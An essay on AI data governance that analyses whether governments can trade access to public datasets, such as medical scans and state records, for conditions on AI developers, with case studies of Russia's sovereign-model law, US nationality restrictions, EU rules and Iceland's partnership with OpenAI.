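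Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) argues that unclear or unpredictable rules also favour established companies, which can treat uncertainty as a business cost. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found some evidence of this in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, a study of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the overall change disappeared by the end of that year, so the law's arrival may have mattered more than its permanent costs. The study also concerned advertising and tracking tools, which are very different from health data.

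Closed systems have an important advantage for small firms because a large company can't take the records to its own data centre and may have to train its model on the same machines as everyone else. If the secure environment offers every user the same processors at the same price, large firms lose part of the computing advantage that makes a free download worth so much more to them. The benefit to small firms would shrink if wealthy users could pay for much more powerful environments or bring in large private datasets to combine with the public ones.

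Experience with confidential US census data suggests that restricted data mainly benefit the people who can reach them. For many years researchers could analyse these records only inside approved centres, which gradually opened in more cities. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, found that when a centre opened, economists with access to it published more in leading journals. Remote access removes the need to travel, but users still need approval and the skill to work within the system.

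Governments could make applying easier by reusing the work of earlier applicants. The first company to request linked cancer scans and blood tests has to explain exactly which records it needs and how to combine them. If the company asks, the authority can keep the instructions for recreating the dataset after it deletes the data, under the European health regulation. If authorities offered those instructions to later applicants, a start-up could request a dataset that a larger company had already worked out how to build.

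## Can governments use data access to steer developers?

A government's leverage over an AI developer comes from its ability to grant or withhold data. A developer with other options will accept a condition only if:

cost of the condition < value of access − value of the best substitute

Suppose access to a country's medical scans is worth 50 to a company, and similar scans from private hospitals abroad are worth 35 after the company pays for them. The government can then impose conditions that cost the company up to 15. If the conditions cost more than that, the company will buy the hospitals' scans instead.

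The government has much less leverage once the company has a copy of the data. If the existing archive accounts for 45 of the 50 and future scans for only 5, the government can threaten to withhold only those 5. A condition that leaves the company 12 worse off was worth accepting before the download, but afterwards the company would do better to break it and lose the updates. A government therefore has to get what it wants before it hands over the data, or keep the data in a system it controls.

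Governments can also make laws, which bind a company whether or not it uses public data. Data access adds most to a government's power when a developer is outside its jurisdiction, or when the government wants to set a condition that it can't impose on everyone by law.

A government can use data access to steer a developer only if the data are valuable and hard to replace, the government can detect breaches of the access terms, and the developer believes the government would cut off access.

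### What access is worth

Private deals show roughly what developers will pay for text. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Few national archives of ordinary text are likely to be worth more than these amounts to a single developer.

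If so, a government could ask a large developer to meet conditions that cost up to some tens of millions of dollars a year. That amount would easily cover crediting sources, disclosing which datasets went into a model or testing whether it has memorised people's records. It probably wouldn't cover delaying a flagship model by several months or publishing its weights.

Records that nobody else holds could be worth considerably more to developers than data they can get elsewhere. Some companies already lobby for government data. In Russia, businesses asked two ministries to create a closed platform where they could train models on state data, according to Vedomosti's *Бизнесу могут упростить доступ к госданным для обучения ИИ* (2026). But asking takes little effort, so the request isn't evidence of what conditions those businesses would accept.

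### Substitutes

A speaker in Realnoe Vremya's *AI will be trained on government data*, a Russian news report, objects that companies already train models on data they collect themselves. Developers of general models can also scrape the web, license books and news, or generate synthetic text, so they lose very little if a government withholds its parliamentary debates.

Sometimes the best substitute is another government's data. If Denmark offers scans much like Finland's on easier terms, Finland can't demand much. Suppose the two countries agree on the same condition, and the company's next best option falls from 35 to 10. The most they can ask for rises from 15 to 40, even though neither has collected more scans.

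The European health scheme applies the same list of banned uses in all 27 EU countries. This leaves a developer with fewer alternatives, though it can still look for data outside the EU or make a private agreement with a hospital.

### Noticing a breach

A developer also has to think it might get caught. If it cares only about money, it will keep a promise when:

cost of keeping the promise < chance of detection × loss if caught

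If a promise costs a developer 10 to keep, and breaking it carries a 20% chance of being caught and losing future access worth 30, the expected loss is only 6, so the developer will break it. Raising the chance of detection to 50% raises the expected loss to 15, which is more than the cost of keeping the promise. Fines also raise the expected loss, and the European health scheme's fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover could be many times the value of the data.

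Governments can make some breaches easier to detect by hiding invented passages in a dataset, much as developers add made-up records to test for memorisation. Meeus and colleagues (2024) tried this with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. When they repeated a 100-token passage 1,000 times, a test could distinguish it from a similar passage absent from the training data about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to prove a breach from one passage, though a publisher could use many. Cleaning the data would also remove passages repeated that often.

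Even a perfect test would show only that a developer had used the data. Many conditions, such as a promise not to sell the model to advertisers, concern what happens later. Officials can watch the training in a secure environment, but they can't see what a customer does with a model after it has passed the output check and left.

### Cutting off access

Many governments have given up the power to withhold data. An open licence usually can't be revoked for one disliked company, and EU law requires public bodies to make high-value datasets available to everyone. The European weather centre that produces ERA5 opened its whole catalogue of live forecasts in October 2025, even though live data are what a forecasting company most depends on.

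Weather forecasters in every country depend on observations from other countries, and members of the World Meteorological Organization have agreed to exchange the most important ones for free. A government that carried out a threat to cut off a foreign developer by closing its weather feeds could lose observations it needs for its own storm warnings.

Another reason to doubt the threat is that a government can't take its records back out of a finished model. However, a court or regulator can sometimes have the whole model destroyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The threat of deletion is strong against a company within the regulator's reach, but much weaker against a foreign company or once the weights are public.

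### Russia's draft rules

Russia plans to make access to state data depend partly on whether a model's answers respect official values. A law of 26 July 2026 covers "large foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. On 27 November the digital ministry announced draft rules for implementing the law.

The data rules apply only to models that the government has recognised as "sovereign" or "national", according to Garant's *Разработчики больших фундаментальных моделей ИИ получат доступ к данным ГИС* (2026), a legal news report on the draft. Access therefore does depend on status. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what both kinds of model need:

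- *Russian control.* The Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must hold more than half the votes in the company. A founder with 60% of the shares and a second passport would disqualify it.
- *Russian data centres.* The model must process requests and store data in Russia, in facilities that a Russian entity owns.
- *Approved content.* Reviewers must confirm that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

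A sovereign model must also be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model can use foreign open-source components if the Russian developer controls its main characteristics and can retrain it freely.

Kommersant's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) and Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describe how a developer would get either status:

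1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examines the model, including its compliance with traditional values.
2. The developer applies to the digital ministry, which checks the documents.
3. The ministry asks the security bodies for their approval.
4. A government commission makes the final decision.
5. The ministry adds the model to a public register.

The developer could then apply for datasets from a catalogue, or ask officials to prepare data that isn't in it yet. The developer would keep the rights to any model it trained. The rules would run from 1 March 2027 to 1 March 2033.

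An earlier version of the law required security approval for data access itself. In May, www1.ru (2026) reported that developers would need this approval from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and FSTEC, which oversees technical security and export controls. Under the November procedure, the security bodies approve the model's status, and therefore everything that comes with that status.

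#### Would the data change what developers do?

Status brings other benefits that are probably worth more than the data. The government can reserve whole sectors for models that have it, and their developers can train on published copyrighted works without permission if no technical measures restrict access (sl.legal, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026). The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants these models to have priority in schools, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure (Profile, *Шадаев*, 2026). A company that sells to hospitals and ministries would almost certainly apply for status even if it came with no data.

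The draft also leaves out much of the most useful data. It excludes personal data, official secrets and anything restricted by contract, so detailed hospital records would stay closed. It exempts the media and their founders, which may well keep the archives of Russia's state broadcaster and the news agency TASS closed too. Both are federal enterprises, whose information systems the rules would otherwise cover.

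Another weakness is that only large foundation models qualify. A program that just finds tumours on scans isn't general enough to count as one, so its developer couldn't get state data this way. General language models would qualify, but they probably have the least to gain from more official text.

Reviewers can hardly test a model's values before it exists, so a developer would apparently have to train a model first and then use state data to improve it. If each new version needs another review, officials could check the effect of the new data, but the developer would have to wait every time. If a model's status carries over to new versions, the developer could change its answers considerably after passing.

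Aleksandr Sidyakin, who chairs the parliamentary committee on digital development, said in October that only sovereign and national models should get the data, under the same rules for large companies and small teams (RAPSI, *"Единая Россия" предложила Минцифры закрепить перечень госданных для обучения ИИ*, 2026). Small teams would still find it harder to qualify, since they have fewer people to prepare documents and wait for four official bodies. The law firm Firm.One expects high entry costs, state support and reserved sectors together to expose developers with sovereign or national status to claims that they dominate the market (*Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ*, 2026).

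The scheme could still influence how Russian companies build models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of the country's major AI systems are based on foreign models. National status lets their developers keep using foreign models, whereas South Korea disqualified Naver for using Chinese weights in one component. The scheme puts stronger pressure on a model's answers, because both statuses require the values review.

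Foreign developers such as OpenAI can't meet the ownership rule, however they change their models. Russian developers can, but Russia could impose the values test on them by law without offering data in return. We therefore can't learn much from either case about whether data access alone can steer developers.

### Limits by nationality

The United States also restricts access to data by nationality, mainly to stop hostile governments from getting Americans' personal information. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 names six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It bans companies from selling large sets of sensitive data to people and businesses linked to those countries. Other dealings that would give these buyers access to the data, such as hiring a Chinese software supplier, are legal only if the company meets federal security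 requirements.

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

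The rule covers encrypted data and, unlike European data protection law, anonymised data. The assumption is that a foreign intelligence service may be able to identify people in the data whom others can't.

The rule also applies to some trained models. One of the Justice Department's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on. A company that knew the chatbot could do this couldn't license it to a buyer linked to a country of concern. This gives American developers a reason to prevent memorisation, at least if they want to sell abroad.

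The rule mostly covers private companies' data and excludes records the government has already made public. For the government's own data, the National Institutes of Health went further in April 2025 and barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access databases. A cancer researcher in Shanghai can't regain access by promising to use the data safely. Rules like this keep developers out without steering them, because nothing the developers offer would restore their access.

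#### Europe's measures against data leakage

The European Commission wants to use access to European data as a bargaining tool with other governments. Its strategy promised three things in 2026:

- guidelines for judging how other countries treat European companies and their data, by June
- a "toolbox" against unfair rules on storing data locally, exclusion from foreign markets and weak safeguards, by March in one part of the strategy and June in another
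- the first measures to protect sensitive data that aren't personal, by September

The toolbox may draw on the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade, investment or access to public contracts when another country puts economic pressure on it. All these deadlines have now passed, and the Commission's web page has few details.

The EU's health regulation already sets this type of condition on data access. An applicant from outside the EU is generally eligible only if its country takes part in the European network or lets European applicants use its health data on terms no stricter than the EU's. The condition depends on the foreign government's policy, so a developer can't satisfy it by changing its model. A large American company could probably avoid the restriction by applying through a European subsidiary.

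The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add some protection for private data by letting companies refuse to share trade secrets that would probably leak to countries with weaker legal protection. Trade secrets remained a priority in the position member states agreed in October, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### Iceland's bargain

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, so a developer gains little revenue by supporting Icelandic. After the country's president led a delegation to American technology companies in 2022, OpenAI made Iceland one of its partners for the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, organised about 40 volunteers to write prompts, compare the model's answers and correct them. An earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had disappointing results.

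The Icelandic government had almost no leverage. It had paid for large collections of Icelandic text and speech, but published many of them openly, so OpenAI could have downloaded them anyway. Giving Iceland what it wanted also took very little effort from OpenAI, since volunteers did much of the work, and it gave OpenAI a good story for its launch. The bargain therefore passes the test even though access was worth little. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised anything more demanding, such as keeping future models equally good at Icelandic.

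Iceland's agreement with Anthropic, announced in November 2025, gives hundreds of teachers access to the company's Claude models in a national education pilot. The agreement doesn't appear to involve any public data in return.

Iceland probably chose well by publishing so much data. A small country that wants every developer to support its language would lose more by keeping its data closed than any one developer would. It can influence models by making its language easier to support, but it can't pressure developers by threatening to withhold data.

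### When the government depends on the supplier

Developers can also have leverage over governments. Suppose withholding data would cost a developer 15, but replacing that developer's software in hospitals and tax offices would cost the government 40. The developer can then ask for data, or for looser conditions on data, in return for staying.

NHS England could be in a weaker position when it next negotiates with Palantir, a US software company. In November 2023 it gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect data across hospitals. The NHS keeps control of the data, and Palantir may not use them for its own purposes. But changing supplier becomes more expensive with each hospital that builds its daily routines around the software. Ukraine has a similar reason for caution, since it built its Dataroom for battlefield data with Palantir's software.

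In early 2026, the AI supplier Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the department six months to phase them out, which suggests that the department couldn't replace them immediately. The government used its power as a customer in this dispute, and access to public data played no visible part.

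Russia could create the same dependence for itself. Shadayev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be on the register in spring 2027. If the government requires hospitals and schools to use only those, it will struggle to punish a developer by removing its status, because the hospitals would have few alternatives. The law reduces this dependence somewhat by allowing models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 to stay until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

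### Has any government traded data for safety?

No government appears to have obtained a safety commitment from an AI developer in exchange for data. A safety commitment here means a promise to test, secure or limit a model so that it doesn't cause serious harm. Promises that only protect the data don't count.

Governments have obtained such commitments without offering companies public data. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release.

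Russia's law comes closest to using data access to steer developers. According to Pepeliaev Group, the developer of a sovereign or national model must take measures to secure it, set rules for its use, updating and retirement, and keep technical documents good enough to assess its safety. A company that wants state data will therefore have to accept these duties. However, the law offers developers with sovereign or national status much more than data, and the duties don't start until March 2027. According to sl.legal, the authorities had set no specific penalties by August 2026.

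The conditions other governments place on data access mostly protect the data or the country that supplies them. American laboratories vet their partners for security, Ukraine guards its footage, and European permits to use health records ban uses such as setting insurance terms. The European ban on developing harmful products is partly a safety measure, but it covers only what a developer does with the health records.

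Governments probably have less leverage over the developers whose models pose the most serious risks, because these are usually the largest developers. They have the best substitutes for public data, and safety measures that delay a major model can cost them far more than any dataset is worth. A small company building a diagnostic tool depends much more on hospital records. A health authority could realistically require it to test for memorisation, publish error rates for different groups of patients and report failures after release. Each condition would cost the company little compared with the value of access to a nation's scans, and the authority could enforce the first two before the model leaves its system.

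Withholding dangerous data may be more useful than bargaining with them. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and found that it performed poorly on those viruses. A government could similarly refuse to release its laboratories' unpublished measurements of what makes a virus more contagious. But withholding data works only while nobody else has published them. Other researchers later recovered some of Evo 2's missing ability by fine-tuning it on virus genomes, which anyone can download.
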